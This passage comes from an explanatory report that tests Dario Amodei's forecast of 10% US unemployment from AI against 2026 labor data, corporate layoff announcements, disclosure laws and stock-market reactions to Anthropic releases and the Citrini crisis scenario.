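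The required pace is higher than the 155,000 a month estimated earlier, which spread a slightly smaller rise over a full five years. Official figures for the last two big rises in unemployment give a sense of scale:

| Period | Unemployment rate | Rise in unemployed people | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 to October 2009 | 5.0% to 10.0% | 7.7 million | 350,000 |
| February to April 2020 | 3.5% to 14.8% | 17.4 million | 8.7 million |
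| November 2026 to May 2030, if the rate reaches 10% | 4.0% to 10.0% | 10.2 million | 242,000 |

To reach 10%, unemployment would have to rise about 70% as fast as it did around the 2008 financial crisis, but for nearly twice as long. Unemployment peaked higher in 2020, but most of the people who lost jobs that April expected to be called back, and the rate was below 10% again by August. After the 2008 crisis, it stayed at 9% or more for two and a half years. Office workers in shrinking occupations would probably be more like the unemployed of 2009, because they would have no old job to return to.

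### Why the rate fell

Between November 2025 and November 2026, the number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 and the number of people with jobs fell by 123,000, so the labor force shrank by just over a million. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell in November for what economists call the wrong reason.

Unemployment in November would have been about 5.0% if the participation rate had stayed where it was a year earlier and everyone this added to the labor force had been looking for work. That is an upper estimate of how high the rate could have been without the fall in participation. Many of the people no longer in the labor force have retired, and part of the change may be statistical, because the Bureau introduces new population estimates early each year without revising the earlier months.

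There is little sign that more people are giving up on finding work. In November, 5.5 million people outside the labor force wanted a job, over half a million fewer than in October. Only 328,000 of them were not looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Amodei also spoke at Davos of "underemployment", and another 4.5 million people were working part-time because they could not get full-time hours. Adding these part-time workers to the unemployed, along with the 1.5 million people who were available for work and had looked in the past year but not the past month, brings the total to 12.9 million. That is about 7.5% of the labor force plus those 1.5 million people, which is also below 10%.

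Analysts read the November jobs report very differently. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the previous two months' figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics nevertheless called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that the economy can't create many jobs because most people who want one already have one. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that other economists were confused by the report.

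Slowing wage growth counts against Weinberg's explanation. Employers normally have to raise pay when workers are scarce, but growth in average hourly earnings slowed from 3.9% to 3.0% over the year, while inflation was 3.7%. Labor demand and supply were probably both weak, which can leave the unemployment rate almost unchanged.

The number of people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year, so few people were losing jobs. But 28% of the unemployed had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, which is a high share when unemployment is 4%, so those who did lose a job were finding it hard to get another.

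### Graduates and office workers

Unemployment among people with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.4% in November, down from 2.9% a year earlier. This counts against the idea that AI is already putting large numbers of office workers out of work. However, the figure covers only people aged 25 and over, so it misses most new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates was higher than the rate for all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data cited in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

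Workers without degrees have done comparatively well. Unemployment among people who did not finish high school fell from 6.8% to 5.0% over the year, though this figure fluctuates from month to month. In *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, Guastella (2026) cites an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market think tank, suggesting that this may be their best job market in years.

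Job openings show a similar split. In June there was about one opening for every unemployed person nationally, but Quartz reported early in the year that listings in professional and business services had fallen to their lowest level in more than a decade, excluding the worst of the pandemic. Employment in finance, insurance and real estate has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025.

### The growth half of the claim

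Amodei's combination also requires GDP growth of at least 5%, and the economy was not close to that either. Employers added about 760,000 jobs in the year to November, or roughly 0.5%. If output per worker grew at 2.0%, the recent rate McCrory reported for output per hour, GDP growth would be about 2.5%, a rough estimate that is half the bottom of Amodei's range. With so little job growth, output per worker would have to rise by about 4.5% a year for GDP to grow 5%.

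Part of the economy does look a little like what Amodei described. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the industries that employ most office workers produce more than 40% of US GDP with about 20% of the country's workers. Their output kept growing over the three years to February 2026. Their employment fell 1.9% from its peak in November 2022, while employment in the rest of the private sector rose 4.1%. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, credits these industries with a surge in national productivity, though the surge is small compared with what Amodei forecast.

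### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and a nonprofit called RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) chart the calculation in *1m+ missing jobs*. The trend would have led to about 33.4 million jobs today, but the actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the gap comes from jobs that were never added.

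The size of the gap depends heavily on the starting year. Levanon's earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs* used the trend from 2015 to 2019 and a somewhat different group of jobs, covering finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in those industries grew by 1.9% a year then, and extending that growth left a gap of 3 million jobs. Levanon thought that "even a generous haircut" would leave 2 million, which is more than the institute's own report found a few months later. A trend that starts in 2015 covers only good years, so it rises faster than one that starts in 2005 and includes the 2008 financial crisis, when employers cut many office jobs.

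Levanon's best evidence that something unusual has happened is how the gap developed. Employment in these industries had returned to its earlier trend by late 2022 and then drifted further below it, whereas the effects of the pandemic should have faded. A correction after too much hiring at technology companies can't explain most of the gap, because the information industry, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of it.

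But a widening gap doesn't point to AI in particular. Any lasting slowdown in growth will produce one, including a slowdown caused by an aging population. The gap also began to widen before AI could do much office work. The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. An aging population alone is not a good explanation, though, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment was falling.

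Both organizations work to help people find jobs. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor, founded RAISE US in 2026 with more than $500 million. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation among its main partners. The companies may prefer a report that recommends training to one that recommends restricting AI, but others can easily check the job count against government data.

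### How jobs can be missing while unemployment is low

The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." Employers can cut jobs without layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled, as they did with young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Job advertisements fit this account, but the change is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. If entry-level jobs normally made up 40% of postings, for example, their share would have fallen to between about 37% and 39%.

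The 1.5 million is also the gap between two lines on a chart, not a count of unemployed people. Many who would have filled the jobs probably found other work, and some may never have come to the United States, since growth in office jobs attracts skilled immigrants.

Even if all 1.5 million had been looking for work in November, unemployment would have been about 4.9%. They make up only 15% of the additional unemployed people needed to raise the present rate to 10%. With Levanon's 3 million, the rate would have been a little under 6%. The gap may still represent a large loss in pay, which the unemployment rate would not show.

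### Goldman Sachs's forecast

Six days after Amodei's interview, David Mericle, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, predicted that net job losses in the industries most exposed to AI would "increase meaningfully" in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026). His prediction is easier to test than Amodei's because it has a date.

He was partly right. In August, Goldman found that AI was clearly holding back hiring, but only in "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, it thought the effect had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Goldman was assessing its own forecast, and official figures are less clear. The financial sector kept losing jobs, but only 5,000 in November, compared with 22,000 in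 a monthly report from early in the year.

There was no wave of layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman now regards it as delayed and expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. To produce 10% unemployment by May 2030, job losses would have to be about 22 times the bank's earlier estimate of a net 11,000 a month.

Another Goldman economist, Joseph Briggs, explains the delay with his finding that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A company that could manage with fewer people may keep its extra workers while business is good and lay them off when sales fall. One in 11 of today's workers is about 15 million people, and unemployment would reach 10% if roughly two-thirds of them were out of work at the same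 time. If they lost their jobs over many years and most found new ones, unemployment would rise far less.

Briggs's finding makes low unemployment during an expansion weaker evidence against Amodei. But it also makes his combination of fast growth and high unemployment less likely, because GDP shrinks in a recession. The two could still occur together during the recovery, as they nearly did in 1983, when many people who had lost jobs in the recession were still looking for work. If companies used AI to replace the staff they had laid off, growth could be faster than it was then, and unemployment could take longer to fall.

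### Forces other than AI

Several other things have affected American jobs since the start of 2025, some raising the unemployment rate and others lowering it.

Lower immigration helps to keep unemployment down by slowing growth in the number of workers. In the autumn of 2026, the adult population was growing by only about 120,000 a month. Keeping the same share of adults in work, 59.3%, therefore took about 73,000 new jobs a month, and employers had added an average of 63,000 a month over the year. If more people had been arriving, the same weak hiring would probably have left more people unemployed. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore a weaker sign of employers' demand for workers than it would have been a few years earlier.

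Federal job cuts have the opposite effect and are easy to mistake for an effect of AI, since many government employees and contractors do office work. The early-2026 report that showed the drop in financial jobs also showed a fall of 34,000 in federal employment. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back on hiring. Tariffs and the war with Iran can add to both by raising the price of imports and fuel. But tariffs and the war are poor explanations for a shortage of office jobs in particular, because factories and transport companies depend more on imported parts and fuel than law firms do, and manufacturing employment has risen by 117,000 since December 2025.

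Some of those factory jobs come from demand for the chips, electrical equipment and buildings used for AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimated 319,000 construction jobs building data centers, more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since 2023. If all of those construction workers were unemployed instead, the national rate would be about 0.2 percentage points higher. Many of these jobs will last only as long as the building boom, so AI's effect on employment could worsen when investment slows, even if the technology doesn't improve.

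The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not survey households in October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so there is no unemployment rate for that month. The comparison here starts in December, so the gap mainly makes it harder to tell exactly when unemployment peaked before Amodei spoke.

### What 4% unemployment rules out

The 2026 figures make the early end of Amodei's one-to-five-year window look wrong. For 10 million more people to be unemployed by mid-2027, the economy would have to collapse on the scale of a severe recession, and Goldman, McCrory and the economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected nothing like that.

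The figures are much less useful for judging whether unemployment will reach 10% at some unspecified time, because unemployment is often low just before it rises. It was 4.4% in May 2007 and 3.5% in February 2020, and neither figure was much help in predicting the rise that followed.

The forecast for May 2030 becomes less likely with each year that unemployment stays near 4%. If the rate is still 4% at the end of 2027, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 350,000 a month for 29 months for the rate to reach 10% by May 2030. During the 2008 crisis, the number grew at that pace for 22 months.

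## What companies say about AI when they cut jobs

Official figures show how many Americans are out of work but not why employers cut jobs, so most claims about layoffs caused by AI rest on what employers say. In the months after Davos, employers blamed AI for far more job cuts than before, while many senior executives denied that it was replacing people.

### Whether executives became more open

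In his May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei urged AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the job losses he expected. Some executives at Davos were blunt about AI replacing workers only when they could speak anonymously. A Big Tech executive, whom Shontell does not name, called AI a human "substitute", and the unnamed head of an Asian technology company expected jobs to fall steeply before recovering. But an unnamed start-up chief told her that AI would create more jobs than it replaced.

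Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the business software company ServiceNow, said on the record that he had vowed a few years earlier not to lay anyone off. He said AI agents had since taken over some of the work in his IT department, and the people who used to do it now managed the agents or had moved to other jobs after in-house training. "We lift them, and we shift them," he said. Being able to say that nobody had been laid off made it easier for him to be open about replacement. But his account leaves out the people ServiceNow might otherwise have hired for the vacancies that retrained employees filled.

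Employers blamed AI for a fast-growing share of job cuts in the months after Davos. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that US-based employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that employers blamed AI for 7% of announced cuts in January, 25% in March, 26% in April and a record 40%, or 38,579 cuts, in May.

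The numbers then fell. Employers blamed AI for about 24,000 more cuts by mid-August, bringing the year's total to about 112,000, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026). They blamed it for only about 9,000 between then and the end of October. In November the number jumped to 20,992, or 28% of the month's cuts, more than 16 times the October figure, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). October's figure was therefore at most about 1,300, or 3% of that month's cuts. AI did not become much less capable between May and October, so these swings probably reflect a few large announcements and changes in what companies chose to say.

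In August, Axios reviewed executives' statements about their workforces. Microsoft's chief people officer and the heads of Etsy and Patreon all denied that AI was directly replacing workers, but accepted that it was changing skills or how people work, according to Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026). Yet employers as a group were still naming AI as the leading reason for their announced job cuts.

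Surveys of executives appear to contradict each other:

- The consulting firm EY-Parthenon found that the share of chief executives expecting AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. The figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026).
- Mercer, another consulting firm, surveyed 825 top executives and 1,650 heads of human resources in 16 countries. The vast majority expected AI to lead to layoffs at their own companies within two years, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *CEOs planning job cuts*.
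- The accounting firm KPMG surveyed 400 American chief executives, and nearly nine in ten expected to hire more workers, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026).

All three results could be true. A company can lay off part of its customer service department because of AI, consider the cut small, and still hire more people overall. The EY-Parthenon result is the best evidence of a change in opinion because it compares answers from two dates. But the first date was a year before Davos, and the comparison can't show when the change happened.

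### Why companies hide AI's role or exaggerate it

A company that admits to replacing people with AI may have trouble with staff, politicians and customers. Employees who fear for their jobs have little reason to help make AI tools work. Much of the public is already wary of AI. In a poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, which 凤凰网 also reports, only about 30% of Democrats and half of Republicans wanted the United States to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with 77% of technology founders.

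Chief executives can also benefit from attributing job cuts to AI, because it makes them sound efficient and may please investors, whereas blaming weak sales or overhiring means admitting to a problem. Critics call this "AI washing" when the cuts have another cause. TechRadar's opinion piece *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story* makes this accusation against financial technology companies, arguing that excitement about AI was hiding deeper problems in their businesses. These companies had cut almost 10,000 jobs worldwide by the end of August. PayPal was eliminating about 20% of its workforce, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had cut 14%, and the payments company Block had shrunk to fewer than 6,000 people.

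Some broader evidence supports the charge. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some companies were cutting jobs anyway. If AI hasn't raised a company's productivity, it can't yet have made many of the company's workers unnecessary. The company may be cutting jobs because it expects AI to do the work later, or because it needs to save money.

Companies can also cut staff to pay for AI, even if AI does none of those people's work. Such cuts are connected to AI, but they provide little evidence about whether it can replace an office worker. The Journal noted that some executives were praising AI's potential to create jobs while their companies were laying people off to invest more in it. Meta began cutting 8,000 jobs in May. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that in theory there should be more jobs if companies raise people's productivity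 faster than they automate.

Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast advise employers that a plan for AI layoffs must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Outsiders can reasonably apply the same test to what companies say. Customers and former staff can check a company's claim that AI now answers most of its billing questions, but "reorganizing around AI" is too vague to check.

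### Amazon, Qantas and Procter & Gamble

In 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AI would shrink the company's workforce over the next few years. When Amazon then cut 16,000 jobs, it said it was continuing to remove layers of management and revive its culture, and that its use of AI was not the reason for the cuts. In February 2026 Jassy told CNBC that AI could create jobs.

Amazon's denial is fairly believable, because the company sells AI services and could have presented the cuts as proof that those services work. But it also had good reason to avoid a public fight about AI and jobs. Jassy's earlier forecast could still come true, since it covered several years.

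The Australian airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs in an "AI-driven" overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture, but the same plan moves some office work overseas. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". If a person in another country takes over the work, AI has not replaced the Australian who did it. But AI might let a smaller team overseas do the same work, so the two explanations can overlap. Duneja mentions a similar case at the telecommunications company Telstra, which cut jobs in its AI joint venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India.

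The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble gave a longer timetable, saying in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. 中财网 reports that it plans to do this through automation. Product supply mostly means making and shipping goods, so many of these jobs are in factories and warehouses. They are a poor match for Amodei's forecast, which is about office work.

This one plan may account for much of November's rise in AI cuts. According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790.

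Ford comes closest to a reversal, though of a forecast rather than a layoff. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace nearly half of American white-collar workers. Ford has since hired hundreds of engineers because its automated tools still need experts to check quality, according to 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026). This doesn't refute Farley's forecast, which was about the whole country, but it does show how easily an executive can underestimate the work that still needs people.

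### What the Challenger tally counts

According to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced. In the same months of 2025, they blamed it for 54,694, or under 5%.

AI's share of announced job cuts rose faster than the number attributed to AI because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. They announced 692,510 cuts in total in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from the same period in 2025. More than half of that drop came from the government, which had made very large cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

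Even in November, AI was not the most common reason employers gave for job cuts. They attributed a third of that month's cuts to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies blaming AI now included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record.

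Challenger's tally counts announced job cuts. Most have not happened when Challenger records them, and the figures for multinational companies include jobs overseas, according to Recruiting News Network's *Layoff announcements just hit the highest level since the pandemic*. For example, some of Procter & Gamble's cuts may be four years away and outside the United States. The tally also misses layoffs that companies never announce. Employers announced an average of about 63,000 cuts a month in 2026, while official surveys in recent years have usually found well over a million layoffs and dismissals a month.

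Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives a higher figure of more than 170,000 people affected in 2026, based on company disclosures, earnings calls and news reports. Challenger's total at that point was about 120,000. When a company names AI as one of several reasons for a layoff, anyone keeping count has to decide how many of the jobs to include.

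Even the higher figure, the 142,393 cuts in Challenger's tally, averages only about 13,000 a month. The number of unemployed people would have to rise by roughly 19 times that each month to reach the 10% unemployment Amodei warned of by May 2030.

### Layoff notices and disclosure bills

In the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require larger employers to give notice before mass layoffs. In 2025 New York added a checkbox to its form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

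In the first year, no employer reported AI as a reason for mass layoffs on New York's form. The National Law Review gives two possible explanations, that AI wasn't contributing to layoffs in the state or that employers weren't reporting it. The second seems likelier for at least some companies, since employers across the country publicly blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025. A company may benefit from telling investors about AI, but reporting it to the state brings no benefit and could attract attention from regulators. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said the checkbox would accomplish little without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

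Other rules are newer or not yet in force:

| Rule | Status | What employers would report | Could it cover jobs never filled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | No |
| California's SB 951 | Takes effect in July 2027 | Whether AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Not through the notices |
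| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, unsigned in late August | AI's effect on hiring and business practices, once a year | Yes, if employers report it |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Layoffs related to AI, at companies and federal agencies | Possibly |

California's law also requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology and to study AI's effect on hiring. It doesn't change the 60-day notice period, penalties or size thresholds, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), so layoffs below those thresholds will still go unreported.

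New York's bill could reveal more because it covers hiring as well as layoffs. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). At the end of August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

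Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in 2025. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. Hawley justified the Senate bill by saying that "experts project" unemployment of 10 to 20% within five years. Amodei gave Axios the same range in May 2025, so his forecast has already influenced the debate over how to test it. Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, said the data would cover "hiring shifts" as well as layoffs.

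Employers have so far responded to AI mainly by hiring less, so a count of layoffs would miss most of whatever effect AI has had on employment. The Burning Glass Institute's estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs is seven times the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since Challenger began tracking it in 2023, though AI did not cause all of the missing jobs.

No form can fully solve this problem. When a manager leaves a vacancy open because sales are weak and the team is coping with Claude's help, even they may not know whether AI was the reason. Studies that compare hiring at companies that use AI heavily and at similar companies that don't are a better guide, because they don't depend on anyone's explanation.

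### Why AI leaders began to sound more hopeful

In late May, Sam Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about jobs. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Employers blamed AI for a record number of job cuts that same month. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* said the change came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs", or stock market listings. Amodei had also sounded more hopeful that month, though he didn't withdraw his forecast.

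The timing does fit, since Anthropic filed for its listing within a week of Altman's remarks, and Rogelberg describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as eyeing large listings. David Autor, the MIT economist, told the Journal that AI executives may have realized it was bad business to say their great new product would destroy the economy. But he also suggested they had noticed the labor market wasn't collapsing.

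Later events count against the listings as the main explanation for the change of tone. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that by September Altman was calling a listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic was still pursuing one even as AI leaders called for a slowdown. A company that had softened its message only to please new investors would be unlikely to sound alarmed while seeking a listing. The tone also changed among executives at Amazon, Meta and Goldman Sachs, which have been public for years. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, argued that past technologies had always led to new kinds of work.

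Public anger is a better explanation for such a broad change. eNCA's *AI chiefs walk back job apocalypse warnings* reports that the industry's earlier predictions had "come to haunt" it as Americans voiced their discontent in polls. This would have worried companies whether or not they were about to sell shares, though it gave those that were another reason to be careful.

The labor data also gave executives an honest reason to change their minds. Altman admitted that a specific expectation had not come true. He also said that, among the companies he knew, those adopting AI most aggressively were hiring the most. A study by the financial technology company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs supports him. It followed nearly 22,000 American businesses and found that employment grew by 10.2% at those spending the most on AI.

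That result is weaker than it sounds, because growing companies have more money to spend on new tools. The study counted a business as a heavy user if it spent more than $30 a month per employee, roughly the price of one or two chatbot subscriptions. We can therefore infer little from it about what companies will do when AI can handle most of a job. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in May that job losses from AI could come before the gains, even if the long-run effects are good.

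## How financial markets responded to the prospect of AI job losses

Share prices did not clearly react to Amodei's Davos interview. They fell a few weeks later, in February, first in response to new tools from Anthropic and then to a fictional account of 2028 in which US unemployment passes 10%. Most of these falls reflected a fear that AI would compete with particular companies. American software shares had recovered by October.

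### The days around the interview

On 20 January the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 2.1%, its steepest drop since October. WTOP's *Wall Street sinks as Trump threatens 8 European countries with tariffs* (2026) links the fall to the president's demand for Greenland. Investors were also reacting to a sharp fall in Japanese bond prices and a Danish pension fund's plan to get out of US government debt, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Sell America Trade Wipes Out S&P 500's 2026 Gain* (2026). Nearly every sector fell. Nvidia dropped 4.4%, although faster progress in AI would presumably help it sell more chips.

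The next day Trump called off the tariffs and the index rose 1.2% (Choe 2026, *Trump TACO trade roars as stocks recover half of yesterday’s loss*). After a further rise on 22 January, it had regained about four fifths of its loss. If the interview had any effect, it was too small to distinguish from that of the tariff news.

Software shares were falling before Amodei spoke. Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January, and shares in Intuit, which owns the tax program TurboTax, then fell 16% in a week, according to The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026). By 18 January, shares in companies that sell software by subscription were down 15% for the year, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026).

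Investors would have had trouble pricing Amodei's forecast even on a quiet day, because he gave neither a date nor a probability. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn, and distant profits count for less than near ones. Suppose 10% unemployment would permanently cut a retailer's otherwise steady profits by 30%, and investors think there is a 10% chance of this happening. If the damage would start immediately, the share price should fall by 3%. If it would start in ten years, and investors discount future profits by 8% a year, the price should fall by only 1.4%.

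Amodei also forecast economic growth of 5 to 10%, which would raise many companies' profits, so it is unclear whether his forecasts should push share prices up or down. He had already given the warning in an Axios interview eight months earlier.

### The Cowork plug-ins

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. Some investors named the release as the main reason a sell-off in software and data companies deepened the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

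Shares in the legal publishers fell furthest that day. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost 16%, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. In London, DIGIT reported falls of 13% at London Stock Exchange Group, 10% at the software company Sage and 7% at the credit-reporting company Experian. The S&P 500 software and services index lost $830 billion in value over six trading days, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

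The plug-ins added to a fear of AI that had weighed on the three publishers since the summer of 2025. Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value in a year. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* explains that the plug-in threatened Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal work more than its database. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that by 12 February investors were looking for other industries that AI might hurt, and that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% in a day.

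### Replacing the product or replacing the customer's staff

AI can cost a software company revenue by replacing its product or by eliminating the jobs of people who use it. Suppose the company charges a customer $100 a month for each of 1,000 employees who use its program. It loses the whole $100,000 a month if the customer builds its own version with Claude, even if all the employees keep their jobs. If the customer instead lays off 150 of them because AI can do their work, the company loses $15,000 a month, even if its program has no rival.

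The February plug-ins mainly raised the first fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, wrote that investors panicked about AI making traditional business software obsolete. A law firm that swaps a Thomson Reuters product for Claude may still employ as many lawyers, and Anthropic said that licensed attorneys should review the plug-in's work. The fall in these shares is therefore poor evidence that investors expected mass unemployment.

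### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) put the second fear at the center. The firm published it on Sunday 22 February in the form of a memo written in June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The investor Alap Shah supplied the idea. The imagined crisis develops in five steps:

1. Companies use AI agents to replace office workers. Profits and share prices rise at first, and companies spend much of the savings on more AI.
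2. The people who lose their jobs find worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people in this position pushes down pay for existing drivers.
3. Consumer spending falls. The best-paid 10% of Americans account for more than half of it, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. Savings delay the drop by two or three quarters.
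4. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to protect their profits, then lay off more people.
5. Software companies default on their loans, which hurts the life insurers that hold the debt. Well-paid homeowners then struggle with their mortgages, lenders pull back, and the slump deepens.

Amodei described rapid growth and 10% unemployment happening together, but in Citrini's scenario the unemployment comes after the growth. The economy grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. It is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and unemployment reaches 10.2% only in June 2028.

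On Monday 23 February, shares in many of the companies named in the scenario fell sharply. In *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, Vlastelica and Ford quote Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist: "Now a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin."

Other news also moved prices that day. Trump had raised a new global tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend, and *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) gives this as a main reason for the S&P 500's 1% fall. Anthropic announced that Claude Code could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000. According to *Wall Street slips on losses in financials, tech* (Dikshit and Chauhan, 2026), shares of private equity firms had been falling since the previous Thursday, when the lender Blue Owl froze withdrawals from one of its funds.

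Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* links several of that day's falls to different worries. The table combines them with other falls from the two sell-offs:

| Company | Date | Fall | What investors apparently feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 3 February | 16% | Claude competing with its legal software |
| IBM | 23 February | 13% | Claude modernizing old programs that run on its computers |
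| CrowdStrike | 23 February | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 23 February | 8.9% | AI hurting software companies it has invested in |
| DoorDash | 23 February | Over 6.5% | Rival delivery apps that cost little to build |
| American Express | 23 February | 7.2% | Well-paid customers spending less |

Only the similar falls in American Express and Capital One shares clearly relate to the prospect of people losing income, but Citrini had also suggested that AI agents would find ways to avoid card fees, which was another reason to sell. Citrini's scenario probably did move the shares of companies it named, because a tariff doesn't easily explain why a food-delivery company's shares fell more than six times as far as the market.

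Investors as a whole took the idea of a crash much less seriously. In the scenario, the S&P 500 ends up roughly 28% below its level just before the essay came out. If the essay caused the whole 1% fall on 23 February, that would correspond to investors raising their estimate of the chance of such a crash by about four percentage points. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell by 0.05 percentage points that day, whereas Citrini imagined it falling by 1.1 percentage points over four months as bond investors noticed the drop in consumer spending.

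The Citrini scenario has a deadline, unlike Amodei's Davos remark, so people can bet on it. A prediction market on the scenario opened on 25 February and runs until 1 July 2028, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*

### The rebuttals

Critics responded within days. Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, according to Daly's *The Convergence Problem*. Loeber's *Contra Citrini7* argued that institutions change far more slowly than Citrini assumed. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* started from Citrini's premise about AI but reached the opposite conclusion.

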